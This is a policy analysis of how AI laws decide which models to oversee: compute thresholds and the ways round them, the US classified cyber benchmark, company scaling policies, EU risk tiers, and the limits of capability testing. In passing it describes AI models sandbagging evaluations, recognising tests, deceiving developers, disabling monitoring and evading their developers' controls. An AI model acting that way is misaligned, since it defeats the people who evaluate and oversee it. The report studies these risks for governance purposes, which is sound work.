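Distillation, in which a "student" model learns from the outputs of a larger "teacher", is the largest gap in how training compute is currently counted. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that it and related techniques can cut training compute by up to a factor of ten. That is probably too high as a general figure, because it rests partly on how much smaller students are than their teachers, and students often don't match their teachers' performance. In the one comparison they plot at equal performance, the best distilled models used 60% less compute, a factor of 2.5. They acknowledge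 that the experiments behind their estimates were not designed to measure savings.

A developer can keep a model below the EU compute threshold even if it trains the model on text from another model that exceeds the threshold. Suppose a company trains a teacher with 500 billion parameters, using 5 × 10^25 FLOP, and never releases it. The teacher generates 2 trillion tokens of text, which takes 2 × 10^24 FLOP. The company then trains a student with 50 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, including that text, which takes 3 × 10^24 FLOP. Under the EU rules, the student's total is 5 × 10^24 FLOP, half the 10^25 threshold, because the count includes generating the text but not training the teacher. If the company published the generated text, the total would fall to 3 × 10^24 FLOP. Whether the company must notify the Commission of the teacher depends on whether the Act covers internal use,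 which is unsettled.

The Commission's rule that one large pre-training run makes one model may close part of this gap. A student distilled in-house might share its teacher's classification, because the guidelines list distillation among the techniques that make models hard to separate. But the student in the example has its own large pre-training run, and the guidelines exclude the teacher's compute "whether or not the parent model coincides with the concerned model". The guidelines do not explain how the two rules fit together.

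New York's law originally addressed this question by covering models made by distilling a frontier model as well as the frontier models themselves, according to A&O Shearman's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. A few months later, on 27 March 2026, the governor signed an amendment that removed the distillation rule before the law took effect, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* records. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the new definition follows California's.

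Pistillo and Villalobos recommend that the law cover a student model whenever its teacher is above the threshold, which is close to the original New York rule. This would cover the student in the example. It would be harder to apply when the teacher is a rival's model, since the developer may not know how much compute the rival used. It would also need an exception for AI-written text that happens to appear on web pages. The EU already leaves such text out of its count because nobody can reliably tell it from other public text. A rule limited to teachers that the developer trained itself would avoid most of these problems.

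Their alternative is to lower the threshold tenfold for distilled models, to 10^24 FLOP in the EU. They counted fewer than 40 organisations with models above that level at the end of 2024. The number has surely grown since. Because distillation is so common, the lower threshold would now cover many unremarkable small models.

| Route | Training compute it might save | Does the EU count close it? | Do California and New York close it? |
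|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | None, but it could hide compute if the law ignored it | Yes for one developer; another company can add up to a third | Yes for one developer |
| Expansion | 20% to 76% | Only if the actual total exceeds the threshold | Only if the actual total exceeds the threshold |
| Distillation | 60% at equal performance, perhaps up to 90% | No, though it counts text generated privately for training | No |
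| Heavy inference | About 99%, in return for 100 to 1,000 times more inference | No | No |
| Training at several sites | None | Yes, but outsiders can hardly check | Yes, but outsiders can hardly check |

### Avoidance and ordinary efficiency

Most developers who use these techniques have good commercial reasons. A small distilled model is cheaper to run and answers faster. Chinese developers, who have had limited access to the best American chips, would want to save compute even if the EU had no AI law. An official who found a capable model at 9 × 10^24 FLOP would therefore struggle to prove that its developer was avoiding the threshold. Motive matters more for deciding whom to punish. It hardly matters for finding dangerous models, because a model that can break into a hospital's network is just as dangerous if its developer only wanted to save money.

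There is no good public evidence that any developer has chosen a training budget to stay below a legal threshold. Pistillo and Villalobos describe how developers could do this but give no example of one that has. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B used about a fifth less training compute than the EU threshold, but Alibaba released it in 2024, the year before the duty to notify began, and a single model near the threshold is weak evidence.

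The lack of evidence of avoidance is not very reassuring either. Economists usually detect avoidance by looking for bunching, an unusually large number of cases just below a threshold. This requires many cases and precise figures, and Epoch AI's public estimates provide neither. If several developers had stopped at 9 × 10^24 FLOP, even the estimates Epoch grades most highly could put their models anywhere between 3 × 10^24 and 2.7 × 10^25, and the cluster would not show up.

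### Who can check a compute figure

Governments currently depend on the developer's own compute figure, a problem California's lawmakers anticipated. According to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), SB 53 lists "external verifiability" among the factors to consider in deciding whom the law should cover.

Cloud companies could partly confirm a developer's compute figure, because they already record which chips each customer rents and for how long. These records can set an upper limit on the compute a customer used. At the speed the Commission assumes for Nvidia's H100 chip, reaching the EU threshold of 10^25 operations takes at least 2.8 million chip-hours, even if the chips never pause, so a customer that rented two million hours could not have crossed it on those chips. At the more realistic 50% utilisation, crossing it takes about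 5.6 million hours. A customer that rented six million might have crossed it, or might have spent some of the time serving users or running red-team tests, which do not count. An inspector would also need to know the numerical precision of the calculations, because chips perform more operations per second with less precise numbers and the EU counts every operation equally.

Software can help distinguish AI training from other computing work. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes classifiers that identified training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs, using signs such as power draw and network traffic. Nobody has systematically tested them on customers who disguise their work. They also would not show which training runs contributed to the same model, or whether text from one model was used to train another.

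A cloud company's records cover only its own machines, so a developer that owns its data centres leaves no such records with anyone else. If a developer divides a training run among three providers, each has records of only a third of it. Dividing the run does not change the total compute counted under the law, but it makes that total harder to reconstruct and the classifiers less accurate. Training one model across distant sites used to be impractical because the chips have to exchange so much data. Newer methods need much less communication, and startups have used them to train models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections. Even on 15 trillion tokens, a model of that size would need only 9 × 10^23 FLOP, so these examples are well below the EU threshold.

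One proposal would have cloud companies add up each customer's chip-hours and raise a warning at set fractions of a threshold, without looking at the customer's code or data. The companies would also have to combine their totals to catch a training run split between them. President Biden's 2023 order called for cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models, but not domestic ones. The order is no longer in force.

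Records from chips could eventually cover companies that own their hardware. The H100 already has counters that track its operations, but Nvidia designed them for finding faults, and someone who controls the chip's firmware (its built-in software) can access them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that tamper-resistant meters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough. Alternatively, a developer could save copies of the model during training so that an inspector can rerun short stretches and check whether the results match. This could confirm that a declared run happened as described, but it would not reveal a run that the developer left out.

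Officials would have to find the chips before they could find undeclared training runs. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) report in *How to Catch a GPU* that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It located the facilities for only 15% of the total, although it searched only for large ones. Satellites can reliably spot data centres above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s. At the Commission's assumed speed, a facility of that size could reach 10^25 FLOP in 23 days, so a smaller facility that satellites may miss could also cross the EU threshold by training for longer.

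For now, the best check is probably to read a company's training logs, invoices and planning documents and to interview its engineers. The Commission can now demand information, but an official still needs a reason to doubt a particular figure. One reason might be that a model performs far better than expected for its declared compute.

### What happened when the US raised its merger threshold

Other areas of law have used size thresholds for decades, so economists have measured how companies respond. In the United States, companies planning a large merger must notify the antitrust authorities and wait before completing it. In early 2001, a change in the law raised the main threshold for deal value from $15 million to $50 million. Notified deals fell from about 4,900 in fiscal year 2000 to about 1,200 in 2002, partly because a merger boom had ended.

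*Stealth Consolidation*, a 2019 paper by the economist Thomas Wollmann, found that among deals that no longer required notice after the change, antitrust investigations fell almost to zero and mergers between competitors rose sharply. Deals that still required notice showed no comparable change, so the end of the boom is an unlikely explanation. The law no longer required the companies to give notice, so they were not evading it, but they seem to have understood that officials were unlikely to look at deals nobody had reported.

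The authorities had kept their legal power to challenge mergers of any size, but Wollmann's result suggests that officials make little use of such a power once the notices stop. This matters for proposals to raise the EU threshold to 10^26 FLOP and rely on the Commission's power to designate dangerous models below it. The comparison is imperfect, since a merger between competitors can be profitable because it escapes scrutiny, while a developer gains less from having a model that officials overlook.

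Companies also game the merger threshold. *Stealth Acquisitions and Product Market Competition* (John Kepler, Vic Naiker and Christopher Stewart, 2023) found about 40% more deals just below it than would otherwise be expected. Their contract terms tended to leave more room to assign a lower value. The Commission's 30% margin for compute estimates gives AI developers some similar room. A developer that expects to use 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP has an incentive to prefer an estimation method that gives 9.5 × 10^24, although the rules require its best judgement.

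US merger rules have an anti-avoidance provision. If companies structure a deal to avoid notice, the authorities disregard the structure and apply the law to the substance of the deal. The Commission's guidelines on compute do not appear to contain a similar general rule. Such a rule would help against a company that moved part of a training run into a shell company, but it would do little about distillation, because almost any developer can give a commercial reason for it.

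### Two kinds of bank report

American banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 by one customer in one day, whether or not anything seems wrong. This duty resembles a compute threshold. Banks must also report transactions of $5,000 or more that they suspect involve crime, which is closer to a behaviour trigger.

Customers soon learned to make several deposits just under $10,000, a practice called structuring. Courts disagreed about whether this was illegal until Congress made it an offence in 1986. The gambler Waldemar Ratzlaf, for example, paid $100,000 of a casino debt with cheques he had bought from several banks, each for less than $10,000. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction in 1994 because prosecutors had not proved that he knew structuring was a crime. Congress removed that requirement the same year. Prosecutors still have to show that the person meant to avoid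 the report, but structuring is a crime even when the money comes from a legal source.

Avoiding a cash report is riskier because the attempt is itself grounds for a suspicion-based report. Four deposits of $9,500 on successive days do not require a cash report, but together they may lead the bank to report the customer. A similar rule for AI could give officials a reason to ask questions when a developer declares a compute figure just below the threshold and its model's test results are unexpectedly strong.

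US financial institutions filed about 20.8 million cash reports and 4.6 million suspicious activity reports in the 2023 fiscal year, according to the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network. Inflation is one reason there are so many cash reports. The $10,000 reporting threshold dates from the early 1970s, and prices have risen about sevenfold since, so it now covers much more ordinary business. Bills introduced in Congress in 2025 would raise it to $30,000. Better training methods similarly make a fixed compute threshold outdated, but they also allow dangerous models to fall below it. Unlike the Treasury, AI officials can expect only tens or hundreds of notices, so they could read them all.

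Anti-avoidance rules also create false alarms. A shop may deposit $9,000 at a time because that is what it takes in, or because its insurance doesn't cover more cash on the premises. In 2017 the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration found that investigators had enforced the structuring law mainly against people whose money came from legal sources. In October 2025 federal regulators told banks that they need not file a suspicious activity report on a transaction near $10,000 unless they have another reason for suspicion. Officials should show the same restraint towards a model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, especially since developers have more innocent reasons for stopping there than most people have for splitting a deposit.

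In banking, the bank files the reports rather than the customer who wants to avoid them, an advantage that AI rules mostly lack. An AI developer measures its own compute, decides whether it has crossed the threshold and writes the notice. The Commission can designate a model that it believes has slipped under the threshold, but somebody has to bring the model to its attention. Cloud companies, whose position is closest to a bank's, currently have no duty to do so under the EU's threshold rules.

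## Can a test of capability replace the compute count?

Distillation and other efficient methods can keep a dangerous model below a compute threshold, whether or not its developer intended this. A capability threshold would still cover that model. The drawback is that nobody can test a model until at least part of its training is done.

### A classified test of hacking ability

The United States chose a capability threshold in Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, about two months after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the order's text in the Federal Register, sets no compute threshold. It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, 60 days to develop "a classified benchmarking process" for the advanced cyber capabilities of AI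 models. The agencies also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".

The same agencies had to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under the order, it should let a developer:

- ask the government whether a model under development is covered;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners";
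- help the government choose those partners, whose early access is meant to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The order does not authorise a mandatory licence or permit for releasing a model. It therefore sets a threshold without requiring developers to notify the government about covered models.

The 30-day period was a compromise. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a draft in May would have given the government 90 days, and some people in the industry wanted 14. The period comes before release to trusted partners, which may come well before release to the public.

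Even so, the government would usually get access to a model much later than it would get a compute notice. Suppose the company in the earlier example, which estimates its compute on 1 March and trains its model in April, plans to give the model to trusted partners on 1 September. An Article 52 notice would be due by 15 March. The 30 days of government access would begin on 2 August at the earliest, 140 days after that deadline. By then the company's own staff could have been using the model for over three months. The order covers models still under development, so the company could consult the government sooner, but it would not have to.

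Under the order, the NSA's director makes the "determination" after consulting other officials. Grammatically, this refers to setting the threshold, and the order is less clear about who decides whether a particular model has crossed it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) reads the order as giving the director both jobs, and objects that no outside expert could catch a mistake. It recommends that government-funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the evaluation standards, while the agencies keep the final decision. These centres do not depend on AI developers for money.

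Developers cannot opt out of the assessment itself. Breaking Defense (2026) reports that the NSA can assess any model and need not tell its developer the result. Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, complains in the article that a developer can neither see nor contest the benchmark behind the label. The order also creates no rights that a developer could enforce in court.

The NSA can test a released model on its own but would ordinarily need the developer's cooperation to test an unreleased one. The America First Policy Institute calls this a loophole, because the most capable models are undisclosed and available only to company staff. The government can therefore apply the threshold without the developer's consent mainly after release, when most of the lead time is gone.

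The order mostly addresses misuse. The Congressional Research Service describes a shift from the 2023 order's focus on AI safety, including alignment with human values, to a focus on security against threats such as cyberattacks. Hacking ability also affects how much damage a misaligned model could do on its own. In a summary of the order, the House Republican Policy Committee (2026) warns of models that carry out complex cyber operations "with minimal human input". A benchmark of this ability can show that a model could break into a network, but not whether it would do so against its developer's instructions.

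### The framework of August 2026

The White House said on 3 August that it had finished the framework on time, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had already commented on a draft. Officials went through the final version with a group of companies on 4 August but did not publish it, so almost everything known about its contents comes from people who attended or heard about the briefings.

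Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the framework covers closed-source models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either phrase. Several officials, rather than one agency, would run the review. The model would stay in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who used it, and the developer's employees would have limited access. Officials encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to public release instead of early versions.

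Limits on employees' access could cover companies' internal use of their models, which Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, calls a blind spot in many earlier proposals. But these limits would apply only during the review. If companies submit nearly finished models, their engineers may already have relied on them for months.

Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also asked the government not to interfere during development with A/B testing, in which a company compares two versions of a model, and that the White House agreed. What the companies accepted in return is less certain. Nolan reports that the meeting's participants agreed to the arrangement, but Campus Technology notes that the White House announced no agreements and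 no participant publicly described one.

The framework leaves out open-weight models. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that it expressly does not restrict them after release, and quotes the lobbyist Joseph Hoefer as saying that it "was never going to be the right tool" for Chinese models such as Kimi K3 or Qwen. The administration also wants American open models to spread. According to Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026), it argues that they cost less, help academic research and let organisations use AI without sending sensitive data to a closed model's provider.

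These are reasons to promote open models, but they do not make an open model's hacking ability less dangerous. If a closed model crosses the classified threshold in August, an open model outside the framework may match it by February or March, based on Epoch AI's estimate of how far open models lag in cybersecurity. An American developer could submit an open model before release, when officials could still influence what happens to it. Officials told companies at the August meeting that they were considering adding such models to the framework, according to Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*. They do not appear to have done so by early December.

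### Voluntary in law, but with pressure behind it

Critics from several political camps call the arrangement licensing in practice. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, cites events in June and July. On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, forcing the company to withdraw them from public access. On 26 June, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. By 8 July, the administration had cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch.

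The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reached the same conclusion in June, before there was a framework. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favours light regulation, told Nolan that the result could be more arbitrary and burdensome than President Biden's approach.

According to Just Security, however, the administration could not lawfully have created a mandatory permit without a statute authorizing it, and courts would quickly have blocked an attempt. The export controls also predate the framework, so they do not show how the government would treat a developer that refused a review. But they do show that the government can take a model off the market by other means, which gives developers a strong reason to cooperate. According to Campus Technology, federal contracts and research funding also give the government leverage.

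Such pressure may partly make up for the missing duty, but it works only on companies that officials know about and can influence, and it gives developers no fixed procedure for appeal. On 3 August, five Democratic senators asked the administration what appeals there would be, which agencies would classify models as national security risks, and whether independent experts would take part.

Smaller companies have a separate complaint. Many developers with less advanced systems seem likely to be left out of the framework, and those that officials did not invite to the briefing do not know what the framework contains. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that a coalition of groups from the left and right wants the framework published, and that open-source developers were largely missing from the preview. Large companies also have the security staff and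 government contacts that a classified review requires. Nolan notes that exclusion could help some smaller developers, who would face fewer obstacles while catching up, but that customers might prefer a product the government appeared to have approved.

### The case for secrecy

The benchmark is the easiest part to justify keeping secret. A detailed public test of offensive hacking could help attackers measure and improve their own systems, and it would also help developers game the result. A company that knows the EU's compute threshold can plan a training run that stops just below it, at 9 × 10^24 FLOP, but it cannot aim just below a score it has never seen. Secrecy also makes it harder for an honest developer to know when it should come forward, so it has to ask the NSA.

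The argument is weaker for the rest of the framework, which the order does not classify as it does the benchmarking process. An official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Londoño (2026), in *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*, accepts that some test details must stay secret but sees no reason to hide the definition of a covered model or the criteria for judging it. Londoño, who writes for the libertarian Cato Institute, also asks how the public would know that a model the government had cleared had no major misalignment problem. The senators suggested an unclassified explanation with a classified annex, which is a workable compromise.

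Other federal testing may also have become less open. The *CAISI Letter* (2026) from Senator Budd's office cites reports that officials told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests frontier models for the government, to stop publishing its findings.

On 1 September, the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued four federal bodies for records about the framework, including its legal basis and participating companies (Allen 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The two sides reached an agreement that month, but the administration later declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner 2026) listed what remained unknown, and no public version seems to have appeared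 since.

As a result, outsiders cannot measure how well the trigger works. They do not know how many models have crossed the threshold, how many developers have asked for a decision, or whether the NSA has ever labelled a model over its developer's objection.

### The developers' own thresholds

AI companies used capability thresholds before governments did. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, set out the protections each level of capability would require. The company promised to pause if it could not put those protections in place before a model reached the next level. Version 3.0, from February 2026, dropped that unilateral promise.

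These policies matter here because they cover AI research and autonomy as well as weapons and hacking. A model that can do AI research could speed up the development of its successors or, if misaligned, sabotage them. Companies usually treat biological and chemical thresholds as misuse risks.

The table compares the thresholds closest to a model's own conduct with what each company says about informing governments.

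| Company and version | Thresholds for AI research or autonomy | Informing governments |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | Fully automating the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company; dramatically accelerating AI progress | Promises to notify a US government body if a model needs more than the baseline protections |
| Anthropic, version 3.0 (2026) | Automating research in key fields; having opportunities for high-stakes sabotage | Relies mainly on periodic risk reports |
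| OpenAI, April 2025 | "High" if the model helps each researcher as much as a very good mid-career research engineer would; "Critical" if it can fully automate AI research | Assigns decisions to company bodies |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Substantially accelerating or fully automating AI research; reasoning well enough to undermine human control by stealth | Aims to share information if a model at a critical level poses an unmitigated, material risk to public safety |

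The 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* contained the firmest promise to notify the government. The security requirement that accompanied its first research threshold triggered this notice. The threshold also required the company to make a case that it had dealt with the risks of a model pursuing misaligned goals, so a test of ability led the company to examine the model's conduct.

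Anthropic's current commitments are less clear. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, has main sections on a safety roadmap, risk reports and governance, with rules on redactions and external review. None of its headings is about notifying governments. A government would probably learn most from the risk reports, which may contain much more than a short notice but follow the company's timetable.

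OpenAI's 2025 *Preparedness Framework* relies on internal bodies. A group of company leaders recommends safeguards, senior management makes the decisions, and a board committee oversees them. OpenAI must sufficiently reduce the risks of a model that reaches a High threshold before deploying it. At a Critical threshold, the company must add safeguards during development, even if it does not plan to release the model.

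The category that deals most directly with misalignment is, unexpectedly, cyber capability. According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, the policy probably requires misalignment safeguards when OpenAI deploys a model with High cyber capability widely inside the company. That makes sense, because a model that can break into other people's networks may be able to get around its developer's controls. Autonomous replication and sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance in tests, seem more relevant but have a lower status. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reports that OpenAI put both among its "Research Categories", for risks that it does not yet understand or test well enough.

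Google DeepMind's promise is broader than a duty tied to misuse, since its capability levels also cover a model's ability to undermine control. But the promise applies only if the company judges the risk to be both material and unmitigated. If the company believes its safeguards work, the policy gives it no reason to tell a government that a model has reached one of the levels. Under the European Commission's reading of Article 52, by contrast, safeguards do not remove a model from the systemic-risk class.

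OpenAI's Astra model shows how a capability threshold can produce an early public warning. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI said the upcoming model may have reached the Critical threshold for cyber capability (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). Governments could learn of this before Astra was released or hurt anybody. OpenAI also said it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. The rewrite was overdue, since commentary had noted that the 2025 version did not specify what responses a Critical capability would require.

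Companies can change their thresholds faster than legislators can change those set in law. Anthropic lists four versions of its policy between 24 February and 26 May 2026, and version 3.4 followed in July. Some of these updates are useful because AI capabilities have changed quickly. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) reports that older cyber tests no longer keep up. But a company could also loosen a threshold as a model approaches it.

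California's SB 53 limits this freedom somewhat by requiring the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. If a company included a firm promise to notify the government in its framework, that promise could become enforceable. The company would still write the promise itself, and it could drop it from the next version if it explained the change.

### Risk tiers and forecasts in the EU

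The EU Code of Practice makes similar thresholds part of a regulatory arrangement. Its safety and security chapter asks signatories to divide each of four main risks into measurable "systemic risk tiers": chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber offence; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The first two mainly concern misuse, while loss of control concerns the model's own conduct, including deception and resistance to changes in its goals. Manipulation can involve either, because a person may direct it or a model may do it unprompted.

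A company must define its tiers by capabilities, but it may also include propensities, meaning what a model tends to do. This option goes further towards measuring misalignment than the US benchmark does. For example, a tier for loss of control could require both that a model can disable monitoring and that it repeatedly tries to do so in tests. Since propensities are optional, a company could also base the tier on ability alone.

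At least one tier must be above the one the model has reached, so that the company has decided in advance what would count as more dangerous. The company must also describe the protections it would need at each tier.

Under the Code, the company then has to estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its existing models has reached. It can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and it has to explain its assumptions and uncertainties. For example, a company whose best model is at the second of four tiers for loss of control might forecast a 20% chance of reaching the third by June 2027 and a 70% chance by December. The AI Office could then prepare for a model the company has not yet begun to train.

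Such a forecast could give at least as much lead time as an Article 52 notice and would give far more information about the expected danger, but it is much less certain. If a company forecasts too late a date, outsiders would struggle to tell whether it was dishonest or was surprised by its own progress. The Code requires signatories to reassess their frameworks at least once a year, so in a fast-moving field a forecast may be badly out of date before anyone has to revisit it.

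Each signatory includes the forecast in the safety framework it sends to the AI Office. It reports the results for a particular model separately, normally by the time the model goes on the market. For a model still in development, the Code does not appear to require a report within a set time after a test shows the model has reached a new tier. A company could therefore discover a dangerous ability in March and not describe it to the AI Office until it releases the model in September.

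Companies also have considerable discretion in setting the tiers, and two companies may draw them in different places. METR (2025) published a sample framework, including a section on risk tiers, to help companies draft their own. It cautioned that it did not consider the sample state-of-the-art or sufficient to reduce risks to acceptable levels.

Compute is still needed, and in practice it still decides which providers the Code's tiers apply to. OpenAI's own policies have a similar division. In May, the company introduced its *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), which explains how it complies with California's law and the EU Code. According to that document, the duties it covers depend on legal compute thresholds, while the older Preparedness Framework does not. The US order has no compute threshold, but it also imposes no duty. A binding duty based on capability would still need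 a first filter that is easy to apply, to decide which developers must test their models.

### Reporting a capability when someone discovers it

A simpler rule would require a developer to tell the government as soon as it discovers a dangerous capability, regardless of the model's size or how close it is to release. Joe O'Brien and colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, proposed a system like this in *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024).

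They modelled it on software security, where a researcher who finds a flaw tells the people who can fix it before making it public. In their version, a developer or outside researcher who finds evidence of a dangerous capability would report it to a government coordinator. The coordinator would assess each report and pass serious ones to the agencies and companies that could prepare a defence. For example, a report that a model can find flaws in hospital software would go to people who protect hospitals. Reporting could be voluntary, mandatory or a mixture. They urged Congress to assign the coordinating role to a government body and clarify the legal position of those who report.

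If a dangerous capability must be reported when it is discovered, nobody has to predict it or agree on a score for it in advance, as a fixed threshold requires. The duty could also apply after release, when a user finds an ability that the developer's tests missed. But "discovery" is vague, and companies need to know how strong the evidence must be. The duty also gives them a reason not to look for dangerous capabilities, so it would work best alongside a duty to test.

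No US law appears to have adopted the proposal as a general duty. The 2023 executive order came closest, requiring reports on red-team results until President Trump rescinded it. Executive Order 14409 creates a clearinghouse that resembles the proposed coordinator, but it collects information about software flaws, not dangerous model capabilities. Officials can learn of a capability through the order's voluntary consultation if the developer chooses to request it. New bills in Congress, including the FRONTIER Act, would change federal oversight more broadly.

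Project Glasswing shows that disclosing a capability when it is discovered is valuable but depends on the developer. Anthropic's early warning about Mythos was close to what O'Brien and colleagues proposed, except that Anthropic chose the partners itself. The proposal also suits misuse better than misalignment. Defenders can patch software that a model has learned to attack, but hospitals and banks can't fix a model that deceives its developer, so the coordinator would need the power to make the developer act.

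## How far can capability test results be trusted?

Every capability threshold depends on testers getting a model to show what it can do. If a dangerous model scores below the threshold, the duty to notify never starts. A low score may mean the model is weak, but it may also mean the testers stopped too early or the model performed below its ability.

### How much depends on the tester's effort

Elicitation means trying to draw out a model's best performance. Testers can reword the instructions, supply better tools, or allow more time and attempts.

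The number of attempts made a large difference in a test of Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Forkast reports that the model had to carry out a 32-step simulated attack on a company's network, the kind of test given to Claude Mythos in April. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for leading US models. But it completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, within a limit of 100 million tokens.

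If a model has a one in ten chance of succeeding at a task on each attempt, a tester who tries once will see it fail 90% of the time. Ten attempts will all fail about 35% of the time (0.9^10 ≈ 0.35), and it takes 29 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success. If a tester does see one success in ten attempts, that is weak evidence of the true rate, which may be well above or below one in ten. An attacker who has downloaded the weights can keep trying until their money runs out.

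Whether a model crosses a threshold also depends on the test and the scoring rule. A threshold set at an average of 20 steps would have missed Kimi K3, although the model had already shown that it could complete the attack. A separate test measured whether models could run unauthorised code on a target. Kimi K3 failed all 41 tasks, while most US models with strong hacking skills completed about 20. Officials who had only that result would have had no reason to expect a complete attack from Kimi K3.

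Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, measured how much the wording of questions can affect test results. They showed models transcripts, asked whether each came from a test or from real use, and scored the answers on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A fixed set of questions that earlier researchers had picked because it worked well on one model understated other models' ability by up to 0.08, compared with questions picked for each model. The oldest and newest of the three OpenAI models in the study differed by only 0.05, so a poor choice of questions could hide the whole difference between them.

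Companies try hard to get the best performance out of a model when they want high scores. The same model can do better in one harness, the software that gives it tools and lets it act, than in another. Moonshot AI's model card *Kimi K3* compares models on a coding test using each rival's best score in any harness. The same rule would suit tests of dangerous capabilities, because the best result anyone has obtained is closer to what an attacker could achieve.

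### Who runs the test

A developer has commercial reasons to want a high score in coding and a low one in hacking. A low hacking score may spare the developer a government review, a delay or expensive safeguards, and it can get a low score by putting less effort into the test. The two abilities overlap, because a model that can find flaws in code for programmers to fix can also find flaws to exploit. Excellent coding results alongside poor hacking results are therefore a reason to ask how the developer ran the tests.

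Outside testers have less to gain from a low score, but they often depend on the developer for access. Brundage and colleagues explain that most outside assessments use only public information and products. A developer that grants deeper access can substantially influence the timing and scope of the assessment and what the assessors publish.

In November 2026 METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information was confidential and could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its broadest conclusions about risk and disclose that it had relied on redacted material. Anthropic's reason is plausible, but the redactions mean readers must take much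 of METR's argument on trust. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors publish shortened reports and give the full ones to company boards and, in some cases, to regulators.

Even a well-run outside test may rely on what the developer tells the testers. When METR examined OpenAI's GPT-5 before its release in 2025, the company answered a checklist of questions about the model. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), the answers made METR more confident that its results were not misleading. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for audits, but consider the top two not yet feasible. At the highest level, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company.

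### Tests that run out of difficulty

A test can distinguish between two models only if at least one of them fails part of it. The simulated network attack leaves little room to measure further improvement. Claude Mythos averaged 22 of its 32 steps in April, and leading US models were averaging 28.5 by the time testers compared them with Kimi K3.

METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, has had the same problem. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that the model completes half the time. In March, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval was so wide because the model could do nearly everything in the test. If a law had set a threshold at 24 hours, nobody could have known whether Opus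 4.6 had crossed it. Small choices in the analysis also began to matter more. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting one mistake cut recent models' time horizons by up to 20% but had a smaller effect on earlier ones.

In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported for METR in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that public models' abilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's original tests had shown time horizons doubling every four months, and the update added tasks that would take people far longer.

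The growth rate of AI time horizons is more certain than their absolute length. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But if METR's estimates of human times were all too high or too low by as much as individuals typically differ, the time horizons would be wrong by a factor of 2.3. The true value of a time horizon measured at 12 hours could then be anywhere from about 5 to 28 hours. If time horizons double every four months, they grow by a factor of 2.3 in about five months, so an error of this size could trigger a legal threshold about five months too early or too late.

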